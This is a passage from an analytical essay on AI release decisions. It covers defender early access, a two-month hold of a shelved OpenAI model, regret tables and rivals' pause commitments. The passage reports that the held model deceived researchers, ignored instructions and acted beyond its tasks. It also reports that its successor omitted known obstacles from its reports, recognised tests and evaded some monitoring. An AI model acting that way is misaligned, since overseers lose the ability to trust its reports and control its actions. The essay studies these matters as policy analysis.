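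Public release speeds up both the attacker and the defender but leaves the attacker ahead. Only early access for the defender puts the defender ahead. Landolt and colleagues cite Mozilla as a real example, which used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release. In their calibrated game, early access was best for both the defender and the developer across the range of capabilities they considered, though those capabilities came from a panel of language models rather than from measurements.

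Landolt and colleagues assume that the attacker stays a model generation behind during the window, whereas Commey allows the attacker to catch up at any time. This difference explains most of the disagreement between their conclusions. A developer could narrow it by recording how soon comparable models appear elsewhere and how long its selected defenders take to deploy a fix.

### A hold that lasted two months

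In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

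OpenAI could accept the hold partly because it was reversible. Its earlier flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was already on sale, and on 17 November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Suppose that the 40 units in the running table are the loss from a year's hold and that this loss builds up evenly. A two-month hold that ends with an acceptable replacement then loses about 7 units. The highest probability of high hazard at which the odds rule allows release falls from 40 per cent to about 7 per cent. A developer is therefore justified in being much more cautious when a hold would be short and end with a good replacement than when it would be indefinite.

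If the developer could reverse a release by withdrawing a hazardous model after a quarter of the damage, at no further cost, the limit would rise from 7 to about 27 per cent. A developer that publishes the weights can't withdraw the model. Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, makes a similar distinction between cheap updates that a company can easily undo and rarer, costlier changes that it can't. Buhai's model predicts that a company publishes less about its systems just before a major change, but Buhai has not yet tested this. If real developers do this, outsiders know least when the decision is hardest to reverse.

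The replacement differed from GPT-6 Astra in capability, usefulness and price as well as safety. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened its restrictions in response, and admitted that they block some legitimate security research and make the model less useful than its predecessor for permitted cyber work. Developers pay 20 per cent less for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra.

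OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But GPT-6.2 was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work, showed more signs of recognising tests, and was better at evading some forms of monitoring. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which OpenAI had found GPT-6.1 Astra deficient. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 improved on the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and nobody outside OpenAI can compare those two models. thezvi argues that matching scores mean OpenAI is falling behind, because the tests become more misleading and alignment becomes harder as models improve.

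The hold also left time for changes that may help in later reviews. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access.

### Rivals and the pause commitment

A hold prevents less harm if a rival releases a comparable model in the meantime. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew this commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

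The running table can include such a rival. Suppose that whenever the developer holds a model, there is a 60 per cent chance that a rival releases one that is just as useful and harmful. For the public, 60 per cent of holds then have the same result as a release. The developer may see it differently, because it loses its customers whether or not the rival releases. If it counts the full 40 units for every hold and adds any harm from the rival's model, the regrets change again. All the figures are illustrative.

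| Threshold | Largest regret without a rival | With a rival, public's losses | With a rival, developer's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 60 | 24 | 2 |
| Middle | 20 | 8 | 10 |
| Strict | 40 | 16 | 40 |

The rival makes the choice of threshold less important for the public, but minimax regret still selects the middle one. For the developer, minimax regret now selects the permissive threshold. With these numbers, the case for relaxing the threshold comes from the developer's lost business, not from any benefit to the public.

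A defender of Anthropic's change could object that the rival's model may be worse. If the most careful developer pauses and a careless one takes its customers, the public gets less protection than if nobody had paused. This is a serious argument when the rival is close behind and has weaker safeguards, and a regulator could ask for evidence of both. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model leaves rivals out, and Gan's includes them only as a fixed deadline, so neither shows how a rival would respond to a pause.

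The developers also partly control the 60 per cent. Each has a reason to release if it expects the other to release, even though both might have held their models if they had expected the other to hold. A commitment that applies only to a developer with a significant lead does little to change those expectations. At most one company can have such a lead at a time, so even if every developer made this commitment, it would require at most one of them to pause, and none in a close race.
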